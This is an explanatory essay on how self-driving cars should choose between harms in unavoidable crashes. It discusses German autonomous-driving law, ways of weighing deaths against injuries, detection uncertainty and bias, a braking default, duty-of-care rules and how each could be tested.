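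The words "reduce harm" need a lot of translation before a car can follow them. Banning all harm instead would be absurd. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, a 2020 paper on machine ethics, points out that such a ban would forbid sudden braking even to avoid a collision, because braking could give the passengers whiplash. "Reduce harm" permits the braking, but only if the planner treats whiplash as less serious than a crash.

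Suppose a car can either brake and hit two pedestrians slowly or swerve and hit a cyclist faster. The risks are invented.

| | Brake in lane | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| People hit | 2 pedestrians | 1 cyclist |
| Each person's risk of death | 2% | 10% |
| Each person's risk of serious injury | 50% | 20% |
| Expected deaths | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Expected serious injuries | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Braking causes fewer deaths on average, and swerving causes fewer serious injuries. If one death counts as much as 10 serious injuries, braking has a harm score of 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 and swerving has a harm score of 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the car swerves. If a death counts as much as 20, the scores are 1.8 and 2.2, so the car brakes. The decision changes when a death counts as much as about 13 serious injuries.

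Section 1e contains no such figure. If its priority for human life were absolute, the car would have to brake, because braking carries the lower risk of death. But it would also have to accept ten broken backs to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death. Few people would want that, so the planner needs either an exchange rate between injuries and deaths or a threshold below which it ignores a risk of death.

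| What the planner needs to know | What German law provides |
|---|---|
| How people compare with property | Human life comes first |
| How an outsider compares with a passenger | The outsider must not count for less |
| Whether age or gender matters | It must not |
| How a death compares with serious injuries | Priority for life, but no exchange rate |
| Whether five deaths are worse than one | No express rule |
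| Whether one large risk is worse than several small ones | No express rule |
| How certain the car must be that someone is there | No figure |
| How much safer than braking a swerve that endangers someone must be | No figure |

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair exaggerate when they deny that the rules limit cars in any meaningful way. A developer can code the Mercedes rule by never giving a passenger's risk more weight than a pedestrian's. The German decree sets figures for ordinary driving, though not for choosing between victims. A car must assume that other moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. It must also stay more than three seconds from a collision with anyone who has right of way, or about 42 metres at a closing speed of 50 km/h, unless the manufacturer documents a good reason for less.

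Publishing those figures would be politically uncomfortable, because a minister who signed a rule equating one death with 13 serious injuries would have to defend it publicly. But without such a rule, a company chooses the number, possibly without ever having to justify its choice.

### What the car can detect

A legal exchange rate between deaths and injuries would not help a car that cannot determine how many people are involved. According to Hölzer, current systems cannot always do this, for instance when one pedestrian hides another. Suppose a death still counts as much as 10 serious injuries, and the car in the example detects one pedestrian with certainty but estimates only a 50 per cent chance that a second is behind the first.

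| How the planner treats the possible second pedestrian | Score for braking | Score for swerving | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 0.70 | 1.20 | Brake |
| Counts half a person | 1.05 | 1.20 | Brake |
| Counts a whole person | 1.40 | 1.20 | Swerve |

A law that required cars to save the greater number would need a rule for counting people the car isn't sure are there. The most natural rule is to weight each person by the probability that they are present, but this assumes that the car's estimates are accurate. If the car estimates a 50 per cent chance that a second person is present, but someone is really there in 90 per cent of such cases, it will repeatedly make the wrong choice.

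Injuries are harder to predict than the number of people at risk. Kirchmair thinks that an algorithm might well detect how many people are in danger on each path, but that predicting whether their injuries will be life-threatening is probably far beyond what technology will achieve in the near future. Geisslinger's planner uses averages from crash records instead. These show that hitting someone at 50 km/h is worse than at 20 km/h, but they can't support fine distinctions between two particular people.

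A car whose software fully complies with a ban on weighting people by age can still treat them unequally, even if it cannot reliably detect age or social status. Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h detects an adult just in time to stop by braking at 8 metres per second squared. If it takes 0.3 seconds longer to detect a child in the same place, it travels another 4 metres before braking and hits the child at about 29 km/h.

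Besides the difficulty of sensing small bodies, Hölzer points to training data with too few people from some groups, and to developers who check a system's average performance but not how it varies by size or skin tone. Better data and testing can reduce the differences, but sensors will still have some limits. Hölzer therefore wants policymakers to decide how much unequal treatment is acceptable. A legal limit on the gap between detection rates for adults and children would probably protect more children than the ban on weighting does, because late detection is a risk whenever a child crosses the road, while weighting is relevant only in rare cases.

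### Planners without a written rule

An inspector can check a hand-written planner by looking for a term that depends on age. A planner that learned from recorded driving may contain millions of numbers and no line stating a rule. If the human drivers left more room for children, the planner may have learned to do the same. Section 1e requires that the system not "provide for" weighting by personal characteristics, and a court would have to decide whether learned behavior that nobody programmed violates that requirement.

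Developers respond by putting checks around the network, such as the validation layer in Waymo's cars. A supplier's talk, *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance* (Kortmann, November 2026), similarly proposes turning legislation into a machine-readable rule set that runs alongside the driving software. The rule set would resolve conflicts between rules in a fixed way and record its decisions in logs and proof trees, which set out step by step why a manoeuvre complied.

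Such records would be very useful to investigators. But Kortmann is the chief technology officer of HELLA IGNITE, and the talk's summary gives no figures for how often the approach applies the law correctly. Doing so is difficult because every vague word in a traffic rule needs a definition before software can enforce the rule. *A Qualitative Analysis of the German Road Traffic Regulations (StVO)*, a 2025 conference paper, found vague wording and unstated assumptions in rules that lawmakers wrote mainly for human drivers.

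A checking layer works best when at least one path is lawful. If the car's learned system proposes passing a cyclist too closely, the layer can reject the proposal and make the car wait. But if one path hits five people and another hits one, both fail the check, and the layer needs a way to rank them. The law doesn't provide the number needed for that ranking, so an engineer has to supply it. A fixed ranking makes the car predictable, but its choices can still be bad.

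Two simpler rules would avoid most of these calculations.

### Braking by default

Hölzer argues that a car facing a crash should brake unless it can predict the result of a swerve well enough to justify swerving. Other road users, including some the car has not detected, may react unexpectedly to a swerve. If the car leaves the road, it may meet loose ground, lose control, hit an obstacle or roll over. Braking adds fewer risks and makes the impact less severe for whoever the car hits. Hard steering also uses tyre grip that the car needs for braking, so a swerving car often hits things at a higher speed.

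Hölzer adds that dilemmas on the road would mostly result from someone breaking the law, and he finds it ethically questionable to resolve them by putting law-abiding people at risk. This is a decent reason not to swerve into a bystander, but a small child who runs into the road hardly deserves less protection for doing so.

Hölzer works for Mercedes-Benz, but he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology and states that the views are his own. A carmaker would still benefit from a braking default, because it is easier to program, test and defend in court than a rule for choosing victims. His technical argument is good, but regulators should want data from people who don't work for a manufacturer before they adopt the default.

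The default suits city streets better than motorways. The table's figures are for a dry road, with braking at 8 and sideways acceleration at 5 metres per second squared, and no delay for detection.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance needed to move 2 metres sideways |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 18 m |
| 130 km/h | 82 m | 46 m |

At 50 km/h, a car needs less distance to stop than to steer around someone. At 130 km/h, it can steer around a stopped van 50 metres ahead, but if it only brakes, it hits the van at about 81 km/h. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to swerve grows only in proportion to speed, so on these figures steering needs less distance above about 73 km/h. A strict rule to brake in the lane could cause avoidable crashes on a motorway when the next lane is empty. Hölzer's version would allow the swerve if the car were confident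 enough that the lane was empty, so whether it swerves depends largely on the confidence required.

The default also does badly in the earlier case of six people in the car's path, five on one side and one on the other. Hölzer could answer that the car may have miscounted, which is a fair objection at night or in a crowd but much less convincing when all six are standing in the open in good light.

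### Following the duties of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and researchers at Ford propose that autonomous cars follow the duties already in traffic law, according to Stanford HAI's article on designing ethical self-driving cars. Drivers owe other road users a duty of care and must obey traffic law, except when they need to break it to avoid a crash. Under the proposal, an autonomous car would do the same. If someone else breaks their duty, for example by driving into the car's lane, the car would try to avoid them without causing a collision with a third person.

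Under this rule, carmakers would not have to invent a morality, because legislatures and courts developed the duties over many years. To follow it, the car needs to know where people are and who has right of way, which it can detect better than people's ages or how badly they would be injured. The duty of care also applies long before a crash, when the car should slow down beside the parked van. Experts interviewed for *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, a 2025 study, give similar reasons for following traffic law. Several said it reflects what the public expects and provides a clear standard when the ethics are uncertain.

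But suppose a child runs into the road, and the car can either brake and still hit the child, with an 80 per cent risk of death, or swerve into a slow oncoming car, with a 1 per cent risk of seriously injuring its driver. That driver has done nothing wrong, so a strict duty not to involve third parties would require the car to hit the child. Most people would surely want it to swerve. Gerdes and the Ford researchers could reply that a reasonable driver would swerve too. They may well be right, but the car's software would still need a limit on how much risk to an innocent third party is reasonable, and traffic law doesn't specify one.

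The rule is even less useful when nobody has broken a duty. If a tree falls across the road and the car must hit either a cyclist or a pedestrian, it owes a duty of care to both.

Obeying traffic law can be dangerous. In *Ethics of automated vehicles*, Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) examine when a car should break traffic rules to reduce risk, using speeding and mounting the pavement as examples. A car that stayed off an empty pavement when an ambulance needed to pass would obey the rule, but the patient might die as a result. The proposal's exception for avoiding a crash would not cover this case, because no crash is about to happen.

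German law brings a person into some of these situations. Under section 1e, if a driverless car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must come to a safe stop. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may approve it. This works well when a delivery van blocks a lane next to a solid line, but it is sometimes too slow for the ambulance and is useless in the last second before a crash.

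### How to test the two rules

Researchers could test the braking default by rebuilding recorded crashes and near-crashes in a simulator. They would run each one twice, once with braking in the lane and once with the best swerve the car could have found from what it had detected at the time. Using facts that emerged only afterwards would make swerving look better than it is. If swerves prevented many serious injuries above 70 km/h and rarely hurt people who would have been unharmed had the car braked, the default would be too strict at those speeds. Regulators would have to decide beforehand how many injuries to third parties are acceptable, because otherwise supporters and opponents of the default would each pick the figure that suits them.

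The duty-of-care rule needs a different test. Researchers could give several traffic lawyers the same few hundred scenarios, ask what the law requires in each, and compare their answers with what the car does. If the car departs from an answer the lawyers agree on, its software is at fault. But the law isn't clear enough to program if the lawyers disagree with each other in a third of the scenarios.

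Testers could look for hidden weighting in a learned planner by running paired scenarios in which only a pedestrian's skin tone or clothing changes, then checking whether the car reacts later or takes another path. Swapping an adult for a child is harder to interpret, because children may move less predictably, which could be a good reason for the car to respond differently. If a car passes 3,000 independent scenarios without a failure, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar cases, but they learn little about situations they left out.

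Germany already gives its vehicle authority much of the power it would need. The decree, as published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, requires a manufacturer to submit a catalogue of test scenarios and, on request, give the authority access to its software and algorithms. Section 1g of the Act also requires data storage after crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves. The listed data include position, speed, acceleration and the software version, but not the paths the planner rejected. From these data alone, an investigator could establish that a car braked and hit a pedestrian, but might be unable to tell whether it had found and rejected a safer path. Lawmakers could add the rejected paths and their estimated risks to the list without first agreeing on the right crash rule.
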